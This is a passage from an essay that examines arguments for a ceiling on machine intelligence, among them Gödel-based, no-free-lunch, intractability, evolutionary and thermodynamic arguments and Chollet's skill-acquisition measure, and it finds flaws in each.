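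If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas will never assert this sentence," it is false. If he never does, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without error. This isn't a sentence of arithmetic, so it is only an analogy, but nobody would take it to show that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked. When A cannot assert something that B can see is true, the reason may only be that the sentence is about A.

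Lucas would reply that people can see that G is true and that the machine cannot. But the machine can prove that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent. According to Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and Lucas accepted that there is no absolute proof that the machine is consistent. People can have excellent reasons to believe that a short list of axioms is consistent, but they would have very little reason to believe it of a system that reproduced everything a human mathematician might ever say, particularly since mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

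So Lucas can separate people from machines only by assuming that people can recognise the consistency of any system that might describe their own minds. That premise is about as controversial as his conclusion. The logician Krajewski (2020) argues that Penrose's version depends on an additional premise that Penrose adopted only implicitly, and endorses the opposite lesson from Gödel, that we cannot prove that we are consistent.

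Even if Lucas was right, he had not found much of a limit on machine intelligence. He conceded that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he called the question it cannot answer niggling, even trivial. A machine's inability to prove one peculiar sentence about itself would not help an investor competing against it.

Some recent writers apply Gödel's theorem to language models without claiming that people are exempt. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) responds to the objection that humans are finite too by accepting that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit when modelled as a finite formal system. This position is consistent, but we can't tell from a shared limit whether humans or machines will do better within it.

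### The no-free-lunch theorem

In his essay, Chollet also appealed to a mathematical result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and therefore that we cannot make a machine arbitrarily intelligent without regard to its situation.

The theorem applies to every method, including human thinking if that is a method. Averaged over all possible problems, people then do no better than chimpanzees or random guessing. But people have solved problems that chimpanzees and random guessing could not, such as how to reach the Moon. Since the theorem is true, the average over all possible problems must be a poor measure of ability.

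To see what this average involves, suppose that we have to predict the third flip of a coin from the first two, and that all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely. Two sequences start with two heads, and one of them ends in heads and the other in tails. The same is true for every other start, so any rule for predicting the last flip will be right for four of the eight sequences. This also holds for longer sequences. After a thousand heads in a row, tails is still as likely as heads, because the two continuations count equally.

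Few people would bet that way, because they think that a coin with such a record is probably biased. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Laplace's *rule of succession*. Assume that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that before the first flip every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

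Before any flips, this gives a 1/2 chance of heads. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6, so the chance of tails is 1/6, not zero. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds.

Laplace's rule gives more probability to lopsided sequences and so has less left for balanced ones, but the loss is small. We can compare two forecasters by how much probability each gave, in advance, to the whole sequence that occurred. If exactly 50 of 100 flips are heads, a forecaster who always says 50% gave that sequence about 8 times as much probability as Laplace's rule did. If 90 are heads, Laplace's rule gave the sequence about 700 trillion times as much probability as the constant forecaster did. Someone who thinks there is even a modest chance of a biased coin should therefore use the rule.

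Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world that contains patterns. A forecaster who always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon notices the cycle and predicts nearly every flip. Yudkowsky placed *Solomonoff induction* above people. It is an ideal method that covers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can run it, but it shows that the theorem allows methods more general than ours.

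Chollet would need a different premise, that people already exploit nearly all the patterns that matter in this world. No theorem about all possible worlds can establish that, because it is a claim about this world and the people in it. He also observed that the intelligences we know of are specialised, an octopus's in being an octopus and a human's in being human. This fairly describes how they came about, but it doesn't show how good a specialist can get.

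### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In the most recent and most technical of these arguments, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that nobody can, in practice, create human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning. They claim that finding a machine with such cognition is *intractable*, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. They don't claim that such a machine is impossible in principle, because they accept that thinking is a form of computation.

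They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The number n measures how long the descriptions of situations are. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. These requirements are very weak, because her program only has to behave like a person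 slightly more often than a random guesser would.

The proof goes by way of another problem, which the paper calls Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

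1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets her low bar.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. If the program does clearly better than chance, a good predictor exists. If repeated attempts never do, then almost certainly none exists.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method does not exist.

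They call the result the Ingenia Theorem and conclude that AI systems built in the near future will at best be "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations, however human they seem.

Guerzhoy's (2024) reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, runs the kind of test described above. It replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. The proof needs no changes, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. Because one could still insist that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task, Guerzhoy adds a task that is clearly tractable. The proof would also rule out learning to tell images whose average brightness is below the midpoint of the scale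 from images above it.

The substitution shows that the argument contains an error, which Guerzhoy also located. The informal description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including ones built from cryptographic functions, which are designed to look like noise. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn all of these distributions. But a method for learning human behaviour would have to work on only one, and that one is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Similarly, many types of logic puzzle are intractable in general but include a large family of easy puzzles.

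The method's built-in assumptions also matter. Convolutional neural networks, which led to the breakthrough on ImageNet, learn much more easily because they start with assumptions that suit natural images. Children are an even better example, though not one Guerzhoy uses. They learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. They are probably born with much of what they need, as a defender of the theorem might object, but that only confirms that the right starting point can make the task feasible.

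To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it, in particular, is hard. Guerzhoy doubts that they could do this by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so that records of their behaviour must include the outputs of unlearnable ones. People usually need pen and paper for a long calculation, and learning becomes easier if the records include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may become unreasonable. For example, nobody can predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, and failing to do so doesn't make a machine any less human-like.

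Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. It might still be intractable for reasons nobody has yet found. But even a sound proof of intractability would be about imitating people rather than outperforming them. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing much like them.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody published on 1 April 2017, the same year as Chollet's essay, applies this kind of test to a family of arguments at once. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) present seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human. They concede in a footnote that some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Since the conclusion is absurd, each of the seven must be a bad argument. The paper doesn't name the arguments about machine intelligence that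 it parodies, but at least three are easy to recognise.

One of the seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It might refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any future machine will surely be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others. Kelly objects to the phrase "smarter than humans" in the same way, and Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence is similar.

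Another is the "hard problem of largeness", the claim that even a physically enormous machine would not be large in the deeper sense in which a person can be "larger than life". It parodies the argument from consciousness. Turing quoted a version of that argument from a 1949 lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of surgery, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing again replied by applying the same reasoning to people. If the only way to be sure that something thinks is to *be* it, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. Jefferson may still have been right that machines feel nothing, but it wouldn't follow that their sonnets must be worse.

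The last of the seven arguments in "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" combines Gödel's theorem with quantum mechanics, as Penrose did. After some equations, the paper says the remaining details are too technical for a general audience and concludes that "it suffices to say that supersized machines cannot be made".

The parody shows that these patterns of reasoning are invalid, but size differs from intelligence in ways that matter. Anything big enough is larger than a person by every measure, as a container ship is in height, weight and volume. Measures of intelligence may keep disagreeing, with a machine far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Two blocks bolted together also make a larger block, but intelligence doesn't always add up this way, since several thousand chess players working together lost to Kasparov. And engineers built enormous things long before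 anyone understood how a child's body grows, whereas in 2017 it was much less obvious that anyone could build an intelligent machine without understanding the brain. So the parody gives no reason to think that very intelligent machines are as easy to build as very large ones.

### When the test shows less than it seems to

An argument that proves too much may still have a true conclusion. In 1900, someone could have argued that nobody would ever build a powered aeroplane, because inventors had tried for centuries and all had failed. Someone could have made the same bad argument about perpetual motion machines. The Wright brothers disproved the conclusion about aeroplanes three years later. The conclusion about perpetual motion is true, but because energy is conserved, not because inventors had failed.

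People on different sides of these debates have made clear that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, we should still reject invalid arguments for that conclusion. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), an early reply to Lucas, disputes his argument on the ground that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" cannot settle whether minds are machines, but it does not claim that they are.

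The test also counts against one argument for expecting a lot from AI. Some people reason that the slowest and the cleverest humans have almost identical brains, so the human range must be narrow and machines will cross it very quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, points out that a dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living person's. Machines passed the intellectual level of the dead long ago, but that didn't suggest they were about to pass the living.

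One of Grace's readers objected that a dead brain differs from a living one in the most important respect, because it has no electrical activity. That is true, but it supports her argument that similar structure doesn't imply similar ability. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some fast and some barely moving. A slow car may have the same excellent design as a fast one but a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon, even if designing the first rocket car might take two centuries. Similarly, differences between people may come largely from harmful mutations. If so, we can learn little from the range of human ability about how hard it is to design something better.

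A substitution can also be unfair, because it counts against an argument only if the premises stay true. Consider the claim that no machine will ever do better at noughts and crosses than a careful adult, because a careful adult never loses and wins whenever the opponent allows it. If we replace machines with adults and adults with four-year-olds, the conclusion becomes false, since adults play better than four-year-olds. But the premise also becomes false, because four-year-olds often lose. The original argument therefore passes the test, and it is a good argument.

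### Apes, culture and thresholds

The gap between chimpanzees and humans is a strong counterexample to any premise that would make such a gap impossible. Whether a further increase in intelligence would bring similarly large gains is a separate question that depends on what caused the gap, although many people treat the gap as evidence that it would.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to *cumulative culture*, the skills and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. He describes European explorers who starved where local people had lived well for generations. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but lacked their knowledge. Similarly, a person who grew up alone in a forest could not have gone to the Moon any more than a chimpanzee could, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of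 thousands of years without writing or metal tools. The gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved is therefore much larger than the gap between what one human and one chimpanzee could work out alone.

This helps Chollet, who wrote that human intelligence lies mostly in our civilisation and not in our brains. Yudkowsky replied that Chollet's remarks about body, environment and culture are also true of chimpanzees. But chimpanzees have very little accumulated culture, so the premise is much weaker when applied to them, and the substitution works less well here than it does for coordination.

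The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection in a published conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would make a very rapid leap because humans had made one, by biological standards. After looking into the human leap, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had helped cause it, and that training AIs will involve no such shift. He suggested that humans would have developed more gradually if our ancestors had been able to learn from another intelligent species. AI systems are in that position because they learn from us, so they get the benefit of human culture at the start and cannot get it a second time.

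Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages that humans lacked, because people can run more and more of an AI but can't enlarge a human brain or join several into one. Ngo answered that it was hard to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power while it was running. That objection was fair in 2021 but is much weaker now, because developers build models that give better answers when they use more computation on a question. In his earlier reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky had also said that every newborn human has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine could copy what another machine has learned. If so, machines might go through something like a cultural shift of their own.

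Culture could not have made the difference between humans and other apes without brains able to absorb it. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn what human children learn there. So some change in the brain, perhaps a modest one, made cumulative culture possible and had enormous effects through it. The ape comparison shows that a large gap is possible, but Ngo is right that it is much weaker evidence about the size of the next one. It can't establish whether any further change in a mind could have effects on that scale.

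Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether to expect more leaps of this kind. Yudkowsky thought that if human history contains one threshold, such as language or culture, the history of AI will probably contain some odd thresholds too. Ngo expected fewer because he thought people would do whatever AI systems could not yet do, so each new ability would add only a little to what people and AI could do together.

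Someone defending a ceiling could argue that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and that there is little left to gain beyond it. This would answer the chimpanzee question by identifying what separates the two cases, just as never losing separates the careful adult from the four-year-old. But the defender has to describe the threshold without assuming the conclusion. Saying that humans have real intelligence and chimpanzees don't is no help without a reason to think that real intelligence has no higher degrees. The physicist David Deutsch has proposed a more definite threshold, the ability to understand anything that can be explained at all. On that view, machines could surpass us only in such things as speed and memory.

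## Whether the human mind is near a general limit

Few people who infer a machine's limits from human limits defend the premise that connects the two, but some do. They argue that natural selection has already tuned the human brain, that the brain is about as efficient as physics allows, that people can already understand anything there is to understand, or that intelligence has a best possible level and we are close to it. If one of these arguments were sound, it would cover many tasks at once, and nobody would need to ask what stopped people on each task.

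### Natural selection and the brain

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, pose the *evolutionary optimality challenge* to anyone who hopes to improve the human body or mind: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but someone who thinks the human mind is near a general limit can ask much the same about machines. If a slightly better memory had helped our ancestors and had no drawbacks, people born with one would have left more descendants, and by now everybody would have it. Since we don't, a better memory probably had a drawback.

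Trade-offs of this kind are easy to find. Stimulants such as modafinil tend to help people who do badly on mental tests, but often do nothing for people who do well, or even make them do worse. That makes sense if attention can be too strong as well as too weak, because someone who sticks with a failing approach wastes as much time as someone who keeps giving up too early. The psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed every change of expression and could not pick out the features that stay the same.

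But trade-offs depend on a budget. Suppose that a brain has B units of energy to divide between two abilities, and that each ability is worth the square root of the energy it gets:

total = √x + √(B − x)

If the budget B is 100 units, an even split is best and gives a total of 14.1. Giving 70 to one ability and 30 to the other gives 13.8. Anyone who experimented on such brains would find that every change to the split lowered the total, and might mistake 14.1 for a general limit when it is only the limit for 100 units. With 400 units, the best total is 28.3. Trade-offs explain why a brain with a fixed budget is hard to improve, but a machine can have a different budget.

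This model has diminishing returns, since four times the energy only doubles the total. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues that adding brain cells very likely has diminishing returns too. Larger brains need more energy, and their cells are harder to connect. In the human cortex, communication already takes four fifths of the energy. Diminishing returns are a reason to expect each further gain to be harder to achieve, but not to expect the gains to stop at the human level.

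Bostrom and Sandberg think their challenge often has an answer. A trade-off that suited our ancestors may no longer suit us because circumstances have changed. Natural selection may have favoured something other than what we want. Or it may have been unable to produce the improvement.

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, a brain that used more energy was a serious drawback. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, which could not widen much without making it harder to walk upright. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have loosened both constraints for people, and neither constraint ever applied to machines.

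Natural selection favoured traits that led to surviving offspring, which overlap only partly with the traits people now value. Hunter-gatherers, for example, seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Even if selection had produced the best possible brain for raising children on the savannah, we would have no reason to expect that brain to be anywhere near the best possible for number theory.

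Natural selection is also limited in what it can produce. Living cells build with proteins in water, which is why no animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton. Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably could not have produced fast silicon chips. Selection can also get stuck. People would probably have been better off without an appendix, which can become infected and kill them. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection could not remove it gradually.

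Selection is also slow. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 100 people in a million to half the population. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or about 220 generations. In that time, a mutation that made reading easier and had the same advantage would have spread from 100 people in a million to about 125.

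Bostrom and Sandberg warn against relying too freely on the answer that evolution could not have built a particular device. If evolution could have achieved the same effect by another route, we still need to explain why it didn't. No animal could grow a silicon chip, but a better rule for learning from experience needs no exotic materials, and animals have been learning for hundreds of millions of years. The argument from evolution therefore applies much more strongly to how well the brain learns from a given amount of experience than to its speed or size.

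Bostrom has also argued that our place in history gives us reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and says that we filled this role because we got there first. Because intelligence evolves slowly and technology spreads fast, the first species clever enough to build a civilisation would do so before it became much cleverer.

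Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to assume that human intelligence is near the limit, but "stupidest possible" is probably too strong. People had brains much like ours long before they had a civilisation. Something else, perhaps the climate or the size of the population, may have held them back, in which case they were cleverer than they needed to be. A weaker version of Bostrom's point still holds. Unless something connects the intelligence needed to start a civilisation with the highest intelligence possible, it would be a strange coincidence if the two were close together.

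### Energy and the Landauer limit

A more precise reason comes from the physics of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit, a single yes or no, releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is the *Landauer limit*, and Jacob Cannell used it in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) to estimate how close the brain is to the best that physics allows. In outline, he reasoned as follows:

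1. The brain has about 200 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell affects another. Each acts about once every two seconds, which makes 100 trillion operations a second.
2. Each operation is like a multiplication, except that the brain represents numbers by amounts of electric charge and not by digits. At the more precise synapses, this takes about 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer the random noise would be too great. All the synapses together then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
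3. Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes about as much again.
4. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size.

Cannell argued that because the brain doesn't waste much energy, computer chips will have little room left to improve once they match it. That would leave little room for a sudden leap beyond the human level.

A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts Landauer's formula but disputes how Cannell applied it. Cannell's calculation assumes multiplication with amounts of charge, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts (a unit for very small amounts of energy), but physics doesn't require a machine to multiply that way. The minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive full of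 data could drift through space for ever without using any energy. Using the digital figure in Cannell's calculation lowers the minimum for all the synapses to about five millionths of a watt. The brain uses about two million times as much.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy they put into each operation, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Experts interviewed by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy had already doubted that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that nerves burn far more energy than the limit requires even to send a signal as simple as the one to kick a leg (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, expected the machinery that carries a bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the limit (*A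 conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

So Cannell's figure describes what engineers can do with the kind of computer they now build. The main idea for doing better is *reversible computing*, in which a machine avoids erasing bits and recovers most of its energy. It may never be practical, but its lack of success so far is weak evidence of that, because few people have tried. Michael Frank, who works on it, estimated that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020*, 2020).

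Even if Cannell is right about everything, efficiency limits only what a machine can do with each joule, and a machine can use far more joules than a brain. At 10 watts, a brain uses about 88 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about nine dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. By Cannell's figures, a machine as efficient as the brain could run a thousand times faster on about 10 kilowatts, doing a year's thinking in under nine hours for the same nine dollars. On 10 megawatts, a small part of what a large data centre uses, it would take about half a minute. Nobody has built hardware this efficient, but it would not violate any limit in Cannell's argument.

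Heat is a more serious obstacle. A brain-sized machine that used 10 megawatts would be far hotter than the surface of the sun, so engineers would have to spread it out, and its signals would have further to travel. It would still have a large advantage, because wires carry signals at roughly half the speed of light, while the fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second. A signal in a wire could cross a building 100 metres wide in less than a thousandth of the time a nerve signal takes to cross a brain.

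In the comments under the reply, another participant told Cannell that people could simply make more GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Cannell answered that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best GPUs a year. That is a reason to expect progress beyond the human level to be gradual, which was his main point, but not to expect it to stop there.

Cannell acknowledges that his estimate also leaves out software. He compared brains and machines at tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing, and he accepts that the brain is probably very inefficient at recent ones, such as multiplying large numbers. Someone who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses about 3,000 joules of brain energy, while a chip uses less than a billionth of a joule. Mathematical proof and investment are recent tasks too. How efficiently the brain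 does them depends mostly on the methods it has learned, and we can learn nothing about those methods from the Landauer limit.

### Constraints that come from being an animal

The brain also has constraints that have little to do with the laws of physics. *Plenty of Room Above Us* lists several, such as slow nerve signals and the size of the skull, and concludes that the human level is "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker". The table below compares brains and machines on the main constraints. Most of the figures are Cannell's, but the one for output comes from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024).

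| Constraint | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | As much as its owners can supply and cool |
| Signal speed | At most about 100 metres a second | About half the speed of light |
| Steps in sequence | At most about 1,000 a second | About a billion a second |
| Size | What fits in a skull | A building or more |
| Learning time | One lifetime, or at most about 10 billion words | GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from about 100 billion words |
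| Output | About 10 bits a second | A billion bits a second over an ordinary network cable |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a trained brain | Anyone with the file can copy a trained model |

None of the human figures limits a machine, although machines have limits of their own, including the speed of light, heat, money and the supply of data. One of the largest differences between humans and machines is how fast they can output information. Zheng and Meister point out that our senses take in at least a billion bits a second, and they regard the slowness of human output as an unsolved puzzle. At 10 bits a second, a person who talked day and night for 70 years would pass on less than three gigabytes, which two machines could exchange in half a minute. A thousand copies of a program might therefore pool their thinking better than a thousand experts can.

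Some of these constraints come from the physics of nerve cells. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the long fibres that carry nerve signals, may already be as thin as physics allows, or close to it. In much thinner axons, random movements of molecules would set off false signals. Wires have no such molecules, so this limit on axons does not show that thinking in general is near a physical limit.

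Removing a constraint helps only with tasks where that constraint limited people's performance. For example, a machine with all the advantages in the table would still only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who plays without mistakes.

### Whether people can already understand anything

Most of the differences in the table concern speed, memory and size. Deutsch thinks machines could surpass us only in such ways. His threshold is the ability to understand anything that can be explained, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people *universal explainers* because he thinks they have reached it.

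Deutsch's argument relies on what he calls a jump to universality. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole number, so no later system could represent more of them. Computers made a similar jump, and any general-purpose computer can now run any other's programs, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks human thought has made such a jump too. A chimpanzee can learn only a limited range of things, but people can keep inventing new explanations. He adds that we can use computers to improve our speed and memory.

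This argument is better than the mock version in the parody about supersized machines. It would answer the chimpanzee question and explain why the kind of intelligence needed to start a civilisation might also be the highest kind there is.

However, besides the result about computers, Deutsch has to assume that every explanation breaks down into pieces a human mind can handle. Carrying out a program's steps is not enough for understanding, since someone who worked through the best chess program by hand could reproduce its moves without any idea why they are good. People have been remarkably good at breaking explanations down, mostly by inventing notation and new concepts, but it is hard to see why this must always work.

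It is also hard to say which people are universal. Many never master algebra, even after years of lessons. If universality is all or nothing, either those people lack it or they have it and lack something else, such as memory, patience or time. Deutsch would presumably choose the second answer. But then two universal minds can differ as much as a mathematics professor and someone who cannot solve an equation, and a machine could be as far ahead of the professor as the professor is ahead of that person.

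Even if Deutsch is right, a person may not live long enough to finish a computation that they could do in principle. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one word or part of a word. A person who did one operation a second for sixteen hours a day would finish about a billion in fifty years, so producing a single word by hand would take more than 300 such lives. Eight billion people working at once could do the arithmetic in under a minute, but they would need far longer to pass the results around.

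Deutsch's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, but a limit on thinking depends on how much of each is available. If people fail at a task because they run out of time or memory, a machine with more of both need not fail, so the premise that human limits are also machine limits is false for that task.

The value of a speed advantage depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a machine is a million times faster than a person. If the work grows with the square of the size, the machine can handle problems a thousand times larger in the same time. But if each additional step doubles the work, as it roughly does when someone tries every combination of choices, the machine can handle only about 20 more steps. A vastly faster machine would therefore do only slightly better at some tasks, unless it also found a better method. Showing that a task is of this kind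 provides a good argument for a low ceiling, and the argument does not depend on universality.

### Whether learning has a best possible value

Chollet also sets speed and memory aside, but his claim is about what remains, the ratio at which a system converts experience into skill. He compares this ratio to the roundness of a ball. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's page about a test that grew out of the paper, puts this more simply: "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

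He had a good reason for not measuring skill itself. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and could probably learn other things. A chess program might play well because its programmers put the knowledge in, or because it practised on more games than any person could play. Chollet writes that experimenters can "buy" skill in this way with built-in knowledge or training data. His measure corrects for both. Much simplified, it is

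intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

D is the difficulty of generalising, which is greater when new situations are less like those the system has already met. P is the system's *priors*, the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant experience it has had since. If two pupils with P = 1 both learn a skill for which D = 10, the one who needs E = 1 scores 5 and the one who needs E = 9 scores 1.

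A ratio like this can have a best possible value. Suppose we have to find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. If we halve the range each time, ten questions are always enough. No method can guarantee success with nine, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 numbers. A careful person can find the halving method, and no machine can guarantee an answer in fewer questions.

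But a computer asks its ten questions in less than a thousandth of a second. So even where people learn optimally, a machine may do the task much faster, or do a million such tasks at once. Chollet's paper discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately from its definition of intelligence. If his claim is right, it implies a limit on performance in tasks where experience is scarce and there is plenty of time to think, but not in tasks where people are held back by speed or memory.

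Chollet answers that people can get most of these advantages too, by using external tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still keep only about seven in mind at a time and may never see a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A protein's shape depends on how a great many parts affect one another at once. People had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold solved it. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, but counting it on the human side raises the same problem as counting Medallion's software.

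The post that Towell quotes doesn't say how round the human ball already is. One reason to think it is very round is that people seem to need much less experience than machines. By Cannell's generous count, someone in their sixties has met about 10 billion words, a tenth of what GPT-3 learned from. But people also learn from what they see and do. Cannell puts all the information that reaches a person in a lifetime at about 10¹⁵ bits, a thousand times the roughly 10¹² bits in the text that GPT-3 learned from. Chollet's measure counts only relevant experience, and nobody knows how much of what a child sees is relevant to learning a language. Priors are just as hard to count, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

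Even if people learn more efficiently than today's machines, this only shows that the machines are further from the optimum. The same is true of scores on Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which consists of visual puzzles with only a few examples each. Towell takes the human score of about 85%, then well ahead of machines, as evidence for Chollet's view. Machines have since caught up. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024, although it had far more training than any person, so its score does not show that it learns as efficiently as people do. Chollet also designed the puzzles around knowledge as close as possible to what humans are born with, so people would do well on them even if they were poor at learning other things.

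Some evidence suggests the opposite. Cannell reports that EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play. It also worked through a huge number of imagined positions, but Chollet's measure doesn't count computation. A person who plays such a game for the first time already knows about balls, walls and enemies, but the program started with almost none of this knowledge. If we count prior knowledge, as Chollet recommends, the program may have been the more efficient learner.

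*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, calls that paper a good step towards a workable definition. But his formula takes an average across tasks, and there is no single correct way to weight them, a problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised. Towell argues that people are near the optimum only for problems like those our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a handful of allies and rivals. This fits the argument from evolution, since natural selection had a long time to improve how we learn but could do so only on the problems our ancestors met.

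Chollet also holds that once the ball is nearly round, any further improvement is marginal. Whether an improvement is marginal depends on how it is measured. Suppose a piece of reasoning has 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A thinker who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one who gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. Accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point, but the success rate more than doubles.

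To find out whether people are near the optimum, researchers would have to compare them with an ideal learner that draws the best possible conclusions from the same information. For simple tasks, they can work out what such a learner would do. In 2002 the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of an object by sight and touch together, and found that they combined the two senses almost exactly as an ideal learner would. But our distant ancestors also had to judge heights. Chollet's view would become much more plausible if people also came close to the ideal on tasks that no ancestor faced, such as finding a pattern that involves fifty columns of a table.

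## Whether learning from people keeps a machine at human level

Even if human minds are far from any general limit, a machine might stay near the human level because of how it learns. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of which people wrote. That suggests another ceiling argument:

1. The machine learns to do what people do.
2. Something that does exactly what a person does performs exactly as well as that person.
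3. Therefore the machine can at best match its teachers.

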